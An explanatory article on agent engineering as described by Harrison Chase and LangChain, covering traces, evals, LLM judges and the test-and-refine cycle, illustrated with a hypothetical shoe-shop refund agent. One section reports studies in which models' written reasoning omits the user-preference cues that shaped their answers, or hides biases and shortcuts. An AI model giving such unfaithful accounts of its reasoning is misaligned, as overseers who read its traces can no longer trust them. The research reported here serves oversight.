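# Harrison Chase on agent engineering as a new discipline

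## What is agent engineering, and where did the term come from?

Agent engineering is the repeated work of building, testing, releasing, observing and refining AI agents, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. LangChain's *Agent Engineering*, a blog post of 9 December 2025, defines it as "the iterative process of refining non-deterministic LLM systems into reliable production experiences". LangChain is a San Francisco company that makes tools for building agents, and Harrison Chase is its co-founder and chief executive. The post is credited to the LangChain Team rather than to Chase, but he had described an "agent engineer" in a keynote seven months earlier that already contained several of the post's ideas.

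A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce text. Its output can include instructions for other programs, such as a request to look up an order or search the web. Engineers call these other programs tools. An agent is a system in which an LLM decides the next step, usually by calling tools in a loop until the task is done. In the definition, "non-deterministic" means that the same input and code can give different results, and "production" means use by real users on real work, as opposed to a prototype or test.

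In agent engineering, developers find inconsistencies in an agent's behavior, decide whether they matter, change the agent's instructions or tools, and check that the change helped. For example, a shoe shop might give an agent one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds. A customer writes, "These are too tight, can you sort it out?" On Monday the agent looks up the order and offers a larger size. On Tuesday it gets the same message about an identical order and refunds the money at once, though nobody has changed the code and nothing has crashed. Whether the refund was a mistake depends on what the shop wanted, which it may never have written down.

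### Chase, LangChain and LangSmith

Chase was an engineer at the start-up Robust Intelligence when he began building with language models. According to Contrary Research, he made a bot at a company hackathon that answered questions from internal documents and messages, and it grew into an open-source tool. In autumn 2022 he published a Python package of roughly 800 lines called langchain. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) describes it as a side project that collected patterns he had noticed in other developers' work. ChatGPT came out a month later, and developers quickly adopted the package.

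The name LangChain refers to "chains". *Early AI darling LangChain is now a unicorn* (Goldman, 2025) explains that a chain joined an LLM to outside tools and data in a sequence. A simple chain might take a user's question, run a web search, summarise the results and return an answer. Models at the time could not look things up or take actions without these additions.

Chase and Ankush Gola founded the company in February 2023. In *Interrupt 2025 Keynote*, given at LangChain's first conference, Chase (2025) said he built a company around the project because it was easy to get something working with an LLM but hard to make it reliable enough for a business. Agent engineering is meant to solve the same problem.

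LangChain gives away its frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents, and earns its revenue from paid products sold as LangSmith. *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (Deutscher, 2026) describes what each framework does. The original, also called LangChain, connects an agent to an LLM, its tools and its standing instructions. LangGraph can link several agents into one workflow and insert a step at which a person must approve a sensitive action. Deep Agents adds features for longer work, including a planning tool and a file system where agents can keep data. LangGraph grew out of complaints about the original package. Chase writes that, from summer 2023, developers wanted more control because the shortcuts that made the package easy to start with got in the way when they tried to customise an agent for production.

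LangSmith launched in beta that same summer. According to Chase, LLM calls kept going wrong, largely because the model had the wrong information. Developers needed to see what the model had received, then test whether changing it improved the results. LangSmith provides observability, the ability to tell from recorded data what a running system is doing. It stores a trace of each run, a step-by-step record of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. For testing, it offers evaluations, or evals, which score the agent's behaviour on saved cases or in live use. Deutscher adds that a team can keep successive versions of an agent in LangSmith, compare the quality of their output and restore an earlier one if an update introduces a bug. LangSmith also works with agents that use other companies' frameworks, or none.

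### The phrase before LangChain took it up

The term "agent engineering" is older than LLMs. Liu (2001) used it in the book *Agent engineering* to mean the development of "autonomous computational or physical entities" that can perceive, reason, learn and cooperate in a changing environment. That sense covers autonomous systems built with any technology, and it has no evident connection with the present one beyond the name.

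Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for other businesses, uses the term in a sense closer to the present one. Its post *Meet the AI agent engineer* introduces a team of "agent engineers" who design, build and ship agents with its customers. The post is undated, but it lists GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the frontier models, so it probably dates from between mid-2024 and early 2025. Sierra was therefore probably using the title before Chase used it on stage. Like Chase, the post starts from the observation that an engineer can build an impressive demonstration in an hour, but consistent behaviour across millions of conversations is much harder to achieve. Sierra, though, treats agent engineering as a job. The post's author worked on an agent that troubleshoots connection problems with Sonos speakers, and in an advertisement for the role Sierra asked for people to build agents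 that handle thousands of customer conversations a day.

Shawn Wang, a writer and conference organiser known as swyx, brought the phrase to a larger audience at the AI Engineer Summit in February 2025. In his opening talk, *Why Agent Engineering*, swyx (2025) explained why the organisers had made the event an "Agent Engineering Conference" and dropped other subjects, such as open models and computer chips. They had also banned sales pitches. Earlier talks on agents had come mostly from people who made agent frameworks for a living, while the audience wanted to know who was using agents in production.

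The talk's broader subject was AI engineering, the building of products on top of AI models. swyx said machine-learning engineers tended to see it as their own job plus a few prompts, while software engineers tended to see it as ordinary programming plus a few calls to an LLM. swyx expected it to become its own discipline but thought it was "still not there yet", and saw AI engineers moving towards building agents, much as machine-learning engineers build models.

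A later essay based on the talk, Latent Space's *Agent Engineering*, treats agent engineering as a field within AI engineering. Most of it concerns what an agent is. swyx picked out six recurring elements from more than 250 crowdsourced definitions: tools, an intent or goal, control flow directed by an LLM, multi-step planning, long-running memory, and authority delegated to the agent. The essay quotes Chase on control flow. He holds that an application is more "agentic" the more an LLM decides what it does next. Later that year, LangChain defined agent engineering as a cycle of release and refinement, a definition that appears in neither the talk nor the essay.

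### From an "agent engineer" to a discipline

In the keynote of May 2025, Chase was talking about a kind of person. An agent engineer, in Chase's description, combines four skills:

- Prompting is the writing of the text that goes into the LLM.
- Engineering covers the agent's tools, its deployment, and the data pipelines that bring the right information to the LLM at the right moment.
- Product sense is the ability to understand a workflow that people now carry out, well enough to replicate it with an agent.
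- Machine learning comes in mainly through evals, which put numbers on non-deterministic behaviour over time, and to some extent through fine-tuning, the further training of a model for a particular use.

Chase called this a "new profile of builder" and said the balance between the four skills was still unsettled. Ideally one person would have all four, but he admitted that realistically nobody did yet. For now, he said, building agents was "a team sport", and he presented LangSmith as the place where people of different backgrounds could do it together.

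In its announcement of a new funding round on 20 October 2025, LangChain (2025) wrote that reliable agents required an approach combining product, engineering and data science thinking, and called this discipline agent engineering. It used the same definition as its December post, but without the word "production". The December post added a description of the three skillsets and the tasks that belong to each.

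Product thinking sets the agent's scope and shapes its behaviour. It includes writing the prompts, which often run to hundreds or thousands of lines, so LangChain counts good writing as a required skill. It also includes understanding the "job to be done", the human work the agent is to replicate, and defining evals that test whether the agent does that job. In the shoe shop, someone with this skill would decide whether an immediate refund counts as a success.

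Engineering supplies what an agent needs to run in production. Engineers write the agent's tools and build its user interface, which displays output as it arrives and handles interruptions. They also build the runtime, the software that runs the agent. The runtime has to manage the agent's memory, let a long task survive a failure partway through ("durable execution"), and pause when a person must review or approve something ("human in the loop").

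Data science measures the agent's performance and improves it over time. It involves building evals, monitoring and A/B tests (which give different users different versions), and analysing usage patterns and errors. LangChain emphasises usage because, it says, people use agents in a wider range of ways than they use traditional software.

In LangChain's account, this work is shared by people many companies already employ. Software engineers and machine-learning engineers write prompts, build tools, trace why an agent made a particular tool call and refine the underlying models. Platform engineers build the infrastructure for durable execution and human review. Product managers also write prompts, and they define the agent's scope and make sure it solves the right problem. Data scientists measure reliability and look for improvements. Some jobs span more than one skillset, as when engineers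 write prompts, which LangChain lists as a product task. LangChain also describes people passing work back and forth. For example, an engineer traces an error and hands it to a product manager, who adjusts the prompt.

Set beside the keynote, the December list keeps most of the same work and groups it differently.

| Chase's keynote, May 2025 | LangChain's post, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Prompting, as a skill of its own | A task within product thinking |
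| Engineering: tools, data pipelines, deployment | Engineering: tools, user interface, runtime |
| Product sense: understanding the human workflow | Product thinking: the same, plus prompts and the definition of evals |
| Machine learning: evals, some fine-tuning | Data science: evals, A/B tests, monitoring, error analysis |

Data science had already replaced machine learning in the October announcement. Neither text gives a reason, but the tasks in the later version put less weight on training a model and more on measuring an agent that is already in use. Evals are still included, but product people now define them and data scientists build the systems that run them. Fine-tuning is no longer among the skillsets, though the brief mention of engineers "refining the underlying models" may refer to it.

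LangChain also changed its account of who does the work. In December it wrote that agent engineering "isn't a new job title" but a set of responsibilities that existing teams take on. The reversal is smaller than it looks, because Chase had already described the work as a team sport. In May, though, he treated the team as a stopgap until people with all four skills came along, and by December LangChain was treating it as the normal arrangement. Sierra organises the same kind of work differently, with dedicated agent engineers.

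### Agentic engineering

The programmer Simon Willison uses the nearly identical phrase "agentic engineering" differently, to mean writing software with the help of coding agents (Willison, 2026, *What is agentic engineering?*). Coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, write and run code until they reach the goal the user has set. Willison uses "vibe coding" only for LLM-written code that nobody has reviewed.

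Agentic engineering uses agents as tools to build any kind of software, while in agent engineering the agent is the product. A developer who builds a payroll program with Claude Code is doing agentic engineering, and a team that corrects the shoe shop's agent is doing agent engineering. A team that uses Claude Code to make those corrections is doing both. The methods also overlap. Willison points out that LLMs do not learn from their mistakes, but that coding agents can if people update the instructions and tools around the model. LangChain recommends the same kind of update for agents in general.

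Some writers use "agent engineering" and "agentic engineering" interchangeably. Sonya Huang of Sequoia, the venture firm that led an earlier investment in LangChain, wrote a post, *LangChain*, to mark the company's October 2025 funding round. She uses "agentic engineering" in the full title and mostly "agent engineering" in the text, with no difference in meaning.

### The money behind the term

LangChain called agent engineering a discipline in the same announcement that it had raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in a round led by the venture firm IVP. The money was to build "the platform for agent engineering", which was LangSmith. In his own post that day, Chase wrote that reliable agents required more tools than observability and evals, and that the company was adding deployment to make LangSmith a "comprehensive agent engineering platform". LangChain has a commercial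 interest in the idea because the discipline and the product category got their name at the same time.

LangChain also had reason to set itself apart. Goldman reported that by then companies such as LlamaIndex and Haystack offered similar tools, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had added functions that had once been LangChain's advantage. LangChain was not yet profitable. Tom Loverro, who led the investment for IVP, told Goldman that for anyone who believes agents are important to the future, "agent engineering is going to be incredibly important".

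In November 2026 LangChain raised another $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion. *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* (Dina, 2026) puts the company's total funding at $460 million and names CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund, as the lead investor. By LangChain's own count, more than 7,000 organisations now use LangSmith. Chase told *The Wall Street Journal* that an agent's behaviour "is the hard part to control", and that LangChain's products aim to make it easier. The company still uses the term "agent engineering". Its German press release, *LangChain sammelt 300 Mio. US-Dollar ein* (2026), says the new money will go towards expanding the "Agent-Engineering-Plattform".

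## How does building an agent differ from building software or a machine-learning model?

LangChain's case for a new discipline depends on agents being different from ordinary software. Chase has said that it is "easy and lazy" to claim such a difference without saying what it is. He made the remark in Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, a podcast interview, and his answer concerns where an application's decisions come from. Chase (2026), in *In software, the code documents the app. In AI, the traces do*, gives the fullest version of the argument:

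1. In traditional software the decision logic is in the code, so a developer can read the code to learn what the program will do.
2. In an agent, much of the decision logic is in the model.
3. Reading an agent's code therefore does not tell a developer what the agent will do. The developer has to run it.
4. The trace of a run therefore replaces the code as the place to look.

Chase illustrates this with two pieces of code. The first handles a form on a website. A developer can learn what happens when a user submits the form by reading a single function, which validates the input, checks who the user is, calls another service and deals with any errors. The second defines a data-analysis agent in a few lines, which name a model, list three tools, give an instruction that begins "You are a helpful data analyst" and pass on the user's question. These lines don't determine which tool the model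 will call first or when it will stop. Similarly, the shoe shop's code would list the agent's two tools, but a reader could not tell from it which customers would get their money back.

Some agent failures are visible only in the trace, not in the code. Chase describes an agent that makes the same failed call to another program five times before giving up. The retry code works as its developers intended, but the model never changes its request in response to the error message. The trace contains five calls with the same parameters and the same failure.

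An agent becomes harder to follow the longer it runs. In an application that calls an LLM once, code assembles everything the model receives, so a developer who gets a bad answer knows what went in. An agent's model also receives the results of earlier tool calls. Chase told Sequoia Capital that developers do not know what the model's context will be at step 14, because the 13 steps before it "could pull arbitrary things in". Context engineering is his term for the work of controlling that information.

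All this changes how developers debug. In ordinary software, they can use a breakpoint to pause the program at a chosen line, and they mostly consult traces after something has gone wrong in production. Chase says they use traces from the start when building agents. They cannot pause a model halfway through a decision, but they can open the trace just before a bad decision, load everything the model had received into a test screen called a playground, and try a different prompt. When users report that LangChain's open-source Deep Agents has gone off course, the company asks them for a trace from LangSmith, a product that Chase sells and advertises at the end of his article.

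### Inputs, debugging and the meaning of "working"

LangChain's December post makes three related claims about agents. The first is that every input is an edge case, an unusual input that developers did not plan for. Users can type anything, including requests such as "make it pop" or "do what you did last time but differently", which people could also interpret in several ways. Calling every input an edge case is an exaggeration. Charity Majors, a co-founder of the observability company Honeycomb, wrote on its blog in 2023 that the most common requests may be fairly predictable. She attributes the trouble to the very long tail of rarer requests, for which users still expect good results.

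LangChain also claims that developers cannot debug an agent the way they debug traditional software. They have to inspect each decision and tool call, and a small change to a prompt or setting can cause a large change in behaviour. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, a 2026 report based on data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, partly supports this, noting that a change of model, prompt or retrieved information can alter failure rates "without an obvious code change".

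Chase's remaining claim is that "working" is not binary. An agent can be available 99.99% of the time and still do its job badly. In his examples, an agent completes the wrong task, spends ten times what was necessary, or gives correct but unhelpful answers. Conventional error counts miss all of these. Datadog found that 2% of the LLM calls in its data returned an error in March 2026, and that almost a third of those errors came from exceeding a provider's usage limits. Such a figure would not include a refund that the shoe shop never wanted, because the call to the refund tool succeeded.

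Chase told Sequoia Capital that programmers can check much of ordinary software with automatic tests, but that agents do things people would otherwise do, so evaluating them takes human judgement. People can label traces as good or bad, or write out the correct steps. An LLM judge can stand in for them if its scores match theirs closely enough.

How much human judgement an agent needs depends on its job. According to *Production is the New Prototype* (DeVries, 2026), a set of notes from LangChain's 2026 conference, Aaron Levie of the file-storage company Box said coding agents are easier to build than agents for other office work, partly because developers can verify code. They can run tests on a program, though passing those tests does not prove that the program is what the user wanted. No such test can settle whether the shoe shop's customer should have received a refund.

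### How errors compound

A simple calculation shows why reliability is harder to achieve over many steps. Suppose an agent needs 14 steps to finish a task, and each step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 14 are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 14 times:

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49

If an agent takes 14 steps to complete a task, and each step independently has a 95% chance of being right, the agent completes the task without error in only about 49% of runs. If each step is right 99% of the time, the figure is about 87%. For 95% of runs to succeed, each step would have to be right about 99.6% of the time. A developer who tests the steps one at a time could find each of them satisfactory and still have an agent that fails on about half its tasks.

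Real agents do not fit the calculation exactly. Their steps are not independent, since one wrong order number can spoil every later step. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, as Chase says coding agents do when they hit an error partway through a task. If the agent in the example repaired half its mistakes, each step would in effect be right 97.5% of the time, and about 70% of runs would succeed.

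Fixing a mistake depends on something revealing it. A broken program usually produces an error message, but when an agent refunds the wrong customer, it gets a confirmation. Even a clear error message may not help, as with the agent that repeated its failed call five times. Chase accepts that agents are not reliable enough for every use. He thinks long-running agents are best used to produce a first draft, such as a proposed code change or a research report, for a person to review.

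### Is ordinary software really so predictable?

Majors would dispute Chase's picture of traditional software. In her 2023 post she wrote that the days when engineers could predict a system's behaviour by reading its code were "long, long gone". Programs run many operations at once, depend on layers of other software and have users who do unexpected things. She placed LLMs at the far end of an existing spectrum of unpredictability. In Heavybit's 2026 podcast *The System Is More Than the Code with Charity Majors*, she criticised engineers for treating code as the source of truth. Christine Yen, her co-founder at Honeycomb, describes agents in much the same way, saying "it's software. It's weird software" (Zigler, in *Observability makes agentic engineering reliable*). Honeycomb, like LangChain, has a commercial interest here, since it sells observability for software in general.

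Majors is right that reading code was never enough to predict what a large system would do. But when a conventional system does something surprising, an engineer can usually trace it afterwards to particular lines of code and explain why they produced it. When an LLM chooses a refund over an exchange, no line of code contains the choice. Chase acknowledges that the logic is technically in the model's billions of parameters, the numbers set during training, but says developers can't really do anything with them.

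In the article, Chase writes that an agent's "code is just scaffolding", but in the interview he makes the weaker claim that the logic is "not all in the code" and that code and traces together are the source of truth. The weaker claim is more accurate, because developers choose how much to leave to the model. According to a write-up of one of his talks by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2025), if one agent always passes its result to another, the overall structure is a fixed workflow, even though each agent makes its own decisions inside it. In his 2026 talk *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*, Chase described customers in financial services who found Deep Agents "way too scary" and wanted more control over each step. If the shoe shop's code blocked every refund until an employee approved it, a reader could learn that rule from the code alone.

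Chase says that much of the detail developers once wrote as explicit steps in LangGraph has moved into tools and written instructions. People can also read these instructions, and they can learn a lot from a thousand-line prompt about what the team wants, but they can't tell from it whether the model will comply.

Chase also argues that agents need more frequent revision than other software because developers don't fully know what an agent does until people use it. He told Sequoia Capital that he used to roll his eyes when people at LangChain called agent building "more iterative", since software teams also release a product, collect feedback and improve it. He now sees a difference. Software developers may not know whether users will like a button, but they know what it does, whereas agent developers have to keep revising just to make the agent behave correctly. Chase is speaking from experience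 and gives no count of revisions.

The ride-hailing company Lyft ran into this problem, according to DeVries. Before release, its team tested an agent many times with an LLM playing the customer, and the agent succeeded about 90% of the time. It performed poorly after release. The simulated customers had been polite, patient and detailed, while real ones were impatient and answered in one or two words.

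### Randomness and unpredictability

Discussions of agents often conflate non-determinism with unpredictability. A system is unpredictable if developers cannot tell in advance what it will do, whether or not its results vary from run to run. Chase tends to treat the two as one problem. For example, he writes that teams must keep evaluating agents in production because agents are non-deterministic.

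Randomness and unpredictability can occur separately. Suppose the shoe shop removed all randomness, so that its agent always gave the same response to the same message about the same order. The mismatch between Monday and Tuesday would disappear. But a customer who wrote "These pinch, please fix it" might still get a refund while one who wrote "These are too tight" got an exchange, and nobody could have known that from the code. By contrast, a program that rolls a die gives random results, but its developers know exactly which results are possible and how often each will occur.

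LangChain's post comes close to this distinction when it says that simple LLM applications, "though non-deterministic", tend to have more contained behaviour than agents. According to DeVries's summary, the keynote at the company's 2026 conference gave an infinite range of inputs and non-deterministic models as separate reasons why agents differ from traditional software.

Randomness and untried inputs call for different remedies. A team can run the same test many times to measure how much an agent varies, and can remove randomness to make a failure easier to reproduce. Neither step shows how the agent will handle a request that nobody has tried. To find that out, the team needs more varied inputs, and real use is the best source of them. Chase's argument for running agents would therefore still apply to an agent with no randomness, because it depends mostly on the opacity of the model and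 the openness of its inputs.

### What a trace leaves out

Chase writes that traces document "what your agent actually did and why". They are good evidence of what the agent did, and enough to expose the repeated failed call. They are weaker evidence of why it acted that way, because the explanation often comes from the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, which can omit things that influenced the decision.

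Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*. They gave each model a question and a clue to the user's preferences, such as political leaning. In one scenario, the question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The clue appeared in the same words either in the user's message or in a tool call's result. They then picked out the answers that followed the preference and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

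On all 15 models, the reasoning recorded that decision less often when the clue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Agents get much of their information from tools, so this result complicates reading traces to learn an agent's motives. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed a related gap on seven models and widened it on four. The researchers wrote the tool call themselves and had the model continue from its result, so the experiment did not test full agent runs.

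A model can also act on its stated decision even when that decision does not follow from its stated reasons. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had LLM agents play poker and write down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed to break even, the rule they were applying and their decision. When Claude Haiku 4.5 stated its decision in a fixed format, its action differed from it only 0.7% of the time. But in about a third of the model's errors that Wang could classify, the decision contradicted the rule. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed 16.7% to break even. Under its own rule it should have raised the bet, but it only matched the existing one, citing the hand's "marginal strength". DeepSeek-Reasoner's decision contradicted its rule in only 8% of the classifiable cases. The trace lets a reader see that the decision does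 not follow from the reasoning, even if the cause remains unclear.

The problem also occurs outside artificial tests. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found reasoning that hid a model's biases or covered up illogical shortcuts in response to naturally worded questions. Models trained to reason at length did better but still had the problem. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint, so an omission does not prove that the rest of the reasoning is false.

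A developer can investigate why an agent acted as it did by returning to the step before the decision, removing or changing one piece of information, and running the step again. This is a better method than reading the agent's explanation, and Chase's playground already supports it. If the shoe shop's agent stops issuing refunds when a sentence about customer satisfaction is removed from its prompt, that sentence probably mattered, whether or not it came up in the agent's reasoning. The developer should run each version several times because the model is non-deterministic.

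### The comparison with machine learning

Chase has said much less about how agent engineering differs from machine-learning engineering. In his May 2025 keynote, he listed machine learning as one of an agent engineer's four skills but did not compare the two jobs. His 2026 talk comes closer to a comparison by dividing an agent into a model, its context and a harness, which is the code and tools that turn the model into an agent. A team can improve the model by fine-tuning it, the context by giving the agent memory, and the harness by rewriting it. LangChain focuses most on the harness. Chase also says that when an LLM call goes wrong, the cause is more often poor context than a poor model.

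A machine-learning engineer mainly changes a model, through data and training. Frontend Masters' *AI Engineer Is a New Role* similarly describes the job as training models and managing datasets. An agent engineer usually takes a model another company has trained and changes what surrounds it. To reduce unwanted refunds, a machine-learning engineer might collect thousands of past conversations, label the right outcome for each and train a model on them. An agent engineer might add "offer an exchange first" to the prompt, or have the order tool return the shop's refund policy along with the order.

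Machine-learning teams could fairly answer that the difficulties Chase describes are old ones. They have long tested systems statistically, because no model is right every time, and watched for drift, the gradual change in live data that can make a model less accurate. They also know that small changes can have wide effects. In 2015 D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described that problem as "changing anything changes everything", in a paper on the hidden maintenance costs of machine-learning systems. Honeycomb's 2023 post credited machine-learning teams with building evaluation systems in place of conventional tests, and said they have to start with production data to do so. It also recommended "ship to learn" two years before LangChain's post used the phrase. Talk Python, a programming podcast, likewise compares building LLM applications around evals to the machine-learning routine of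 making a test set, measuring performance and repeating.

The best reply is that agents combine these difficulties in a less familiar way. A typical classifier, such as a spam filter, gives one answer from a short list, and an engineer can compare it with a correct label. An agent takes a series of actions, and each one changes the model's next input. Some actions, like a refund, affect the world before anyone can check them. More than one series of actions may be acceptable. The team often cannot retrain the model, because it rents access from another company. But this reply distinguishes agents from classifiers better than from machine learning as a whole. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial and reward, has always dealt with sequences of actions, and swyx notes that machine-learning researchers define agents in those terms.

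According to swyx, software engineers and machine-learning engineers both recognise much of the work as their own, though swyx was describing AI engineering as a whole rather than agents in particular. At the time, swyx put the mix at 90% software engineering and 10% AI, and expected the AI share to grow. Majors said that software engineers who were used to exact tests now had to think about probability and data quality, while machine-learning engineers had to learn to develop products and think about their users.

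## How does the cycle of building, testing, shipping, observing and refining work?

The example of the shoe shop's refund agent shows what a team does at each step of the cycle. All the shop's figures are invented.

### Building and testing

The shop first decides how much to leave to the model. LangChain's December post describes this as a balance between workflow, or fixed steps, and agency. The shop can put firm rules in code. Its refund tool checks that the order exists, that the customer bought the shoes in the last 30 days and that the refund does not exceed the price. The model handles what is hard to reduce to rules, such as working out what a customer wants and whether to ask a question first.

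A benchmark of six ways to check an LLM's output, in InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, supports using code wherever it will do the job. Voting among several answers, or asking the model to correct itself, did not make the results more accurate; these checks only held back doubtful ones. The article recommends replacing the model's output with a fixed lookup where possible.

The shop should also keep the agent's set of tools small. DeVries reports that Monday.com, which makes work-management software, built a version of its agents with more than 20 tools for each product area. That version failed because irrelevant material confused the models and costs rose sharply. The replacement shows an agent only the tools relevant to the task.

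Next, the shop writes test cases for the situations it can imagine. Each case has a customer's message, an order record and a description of an acceptable outcome. Testing the agent on these saved cases, rather than on live conversations, is called an offline eval. Writing the cases forces the shop to settle open questions. For example, it decides that the agent should respond to "These are too tight, can you sort it out?" by offering a larger size before a refund. Code can check whether the agent called the refund tool and for how much, but a person or an LLM judge has to decide whether the reply dealt with the customer's problem.

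The people responsible for a rule can help write its test. According to DeVries, compliance staff at the financial company Chime used to explain the rules at the start of a project and approve or block the result at the end. They now write evals with the engineers, who learn of compliance problems within hours.

### Shipping, observing and refining

A cautious shop would start with a limited release, though LangChain's post does not call for one. In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, a recorded talk, Chase gives the example of a refund agent and says a person should approve some of its actions, "definitely when it starts". The shop therefore gives the agent one in twenty refund emails, and an employee approves each refund before the money goes out.

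In the second week, the employee rejects four refunds because they are too large. The traces show that all four customers had ordered two pairs of shoes and wanted to return one. The agent named the right pair in its reply, but it gave the refund tool only the order number, and the tool refunded the whole order by default. The shop searches its other traces for the same pattern and finds three more cases, which the employee had approved without noticing the mistake.

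The shop must now choose whether to change the model, its context or the harness. Crowder (2026) advises basing that choice on evidence from traces in *The agent improvement loop starts with a trace*. The shop could add "refund only the items the customer is returning" to the prompt, but the model might not always follow that instruction. The shop instead changes the tool so that every refund must name a single item.

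The shop then adds the seven failed conversations to its test cases, each with the correct refund. These regression tests check that later changes don't bring back old faults. The shop reruns all the tests, including those that passed before, and finds a new fault. A customer who returns both pairs now needs two refunds, and the agent sometimes stops after one. The shop changes the tool to accept a list of items, runs the tests again and releases the new version to handle one in ten emails.

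Real conversations can also make the imagined cases more realistic. Lyft's simulated customers were polite, which gave its team false confidence. The team then fine-tuned a model on real users' words to play the customer. According to DeVries, the team also defined characters such as the "Refund Seeker" and the "AI Skeptic". The agent's test results then came closer to its results in production.

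### Human labels and LLM judges

The shop found its fault because an employee was rejecting refunds. Chase (2026) argues in *Agent observability needs feedback to power learning* that traces alone are not enough for a team to improve an agent. The team also needs signals of whether the agent's behaviour was useful, wrong or risky. LangChain's November 2026 post *The Agent Lake* describes several sources of such signals. A user may click a thumbs-down button, or a later event may show how things turned out, as when developers accept a coding agent's change. Developers can also label conversations by hand, or an LLM judge can score them.

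A judge that scores live conversations is running an online eval. New messages have no prewritten right answer, so the judge needs a question it can answer from the trace, such as "Did the agent refund an item the customer wanted to keep?" LLM judges are expensive to run on live traffic, so a team may have them score only a sample. In LangSmith, people label traces in an annotation queue, a list of runs awaiting review. LangChain says developers once read every trace but cannot do so at large scale.

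Chase described to Sequoia Capital a LangSmith method called "align evals", which helps make a judge's scores match human judgement. A person labels some traces, and the developer calibrates the judge against those labels. Suppose the shop's staff label 200 conversations, and the judge then scores the same ones without seeing the labels.

| Staff label | Judge flags a problem | Judge finds no problem |
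|---|---|---|
| Bad (20 conversations) | 16 | 4 |
| Acceptable (180 conversations) | 9 | 171 |

The judge agrees with the staff on 187 of the 200 conversations, or 93.5%. A judge that passed every conversation would score 90% without catching any bad ones, so the shop should also check what share of the bad conversations the judge catches (80%) and what share of the acceptable ones it wrongly flags (5%).

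Those figures also let the shop correct the judge's results. Suppose the judge goes on to flag 8% of live conversations. If *r* is the true share of bad ones, then:

0.80*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*) = 0.08

This gives *r* = 0.04, so about 4% of conversations are bad and most of the flags are false alarms. The correction assumes the judge performs as well on live conversations as it did on the labelled ones. The shop should measure the judge's performance on conversations it did not use to write the judge's instructions, and repeat the check when the agent or the customers change. Arize AI, a rival vendor, points out that when a test fails, the team has to decide whether the agent or the evaluator is wrong.

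LLMs have become much better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors LLMs could detect in research papers that evaluate public policies. The best models caught about 30% in early 2025, and one caught 99% in July 2026. But a refund judge also needs the shop to have decided its refund policy.

### How many cases does a score need?

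Suppose the agent passed 80 of 100 test cases before a change and 86 of 100 afterwards. The improvement may be luck. If the shop drew a fresh set of cases each time, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 100) ≈ 0.053

The standard error is about 5 percentage points, almost as large as the improvement. A 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 16. With 1,000 cases each time, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points and the interval runs from roughly 3 to 9. The shop could then be fairly confident that the change helped.

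The shop can learn more from a small test set by running both versions on the same cases and counting the results that changed. If the new version fixed six failures and broke nothing, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. If it fixed 13 and broke seven, the score would also rise by six points, but the evidence of improvement would be much weaker. The shop would learn less from running 100 cases ten times each than from running 1,000 different cases.

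Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. Suppose the agent gets through 300 varied conversations without a serious error. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shop therefore cannot rule out a rate of about 1%. At 1,000 conversations a day, that rate would mean about ten serious errors daily. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 runs with no failures.

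### Automating the cycle

In January 2026 Chase told Sequoia Capital that coding agents were already doing some of this work. With LangSmith Fetch, a command-line program, a coding agent can download traces, diagnose a failure and fix the code. A person then reviews the change. Chase was more optimistic about this method than about reinforcement learning for companies building agent applications. LangChain's Agent Builder, a tool for making agents without code, also let an agent edit its own instruction files when a user corrected it. Chase wanted to add a nightly process that would read the day's traces and update the instructions.

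LangChain released something close to that in May 2026. *Introducing LangSmith Engine* (Tannyhill, 2026) illustrates the product with a support agent that mishandles questions about cancelling a subscription. Engine, itself an agent, groups the bad conversations into one issue, which affects 12% of that week's sessions and began around the time of a recent release. It reads the support agent's code and finds that an ambiguous tool description leads the agent to attempt a cancellation when customers are only asking about their options. It then drafts a better description.

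Engine does not complete the cycle by itself. The product guide, LangChain's *Find and fix your agent's failures with LangSmith Engine*, shows how the work was divided in mid-2026:

| Stage | What Engine does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding issues | Scans traces every six hours and groups recurring failures | Approves a description of the agent during setup |
| Fixing them | Diagnoses the cause and drafts a change | Opens the pull request (a proposal to change the code), then reviews and merges it |
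| Online evals | Writes an evaluator for the issue | Deploys the evaluator |
| Offline evals | Proposes test cases from the failed runs, with expected answers | Reviews the cases and adds them to the test set |
| Follow-up | Reopens a closed issue if the evaluator detects it again | Marks issues as resolved or not worth fixing |

Saltzgaber and Tannyhill (2026) report in *New in LangSmith Engine* that by August, Engine had scanned more than 60 million traces and found over 20,000 issues. They do not say how many of its fixes customers accepted. Engine still did not run its proposed fixes against a customer's test cases, though LangChain planned to add this next. In the shoe shop, Engine might have proposed the first change to the refund tool, but a person would have had to run the tests that exposed the second fault.

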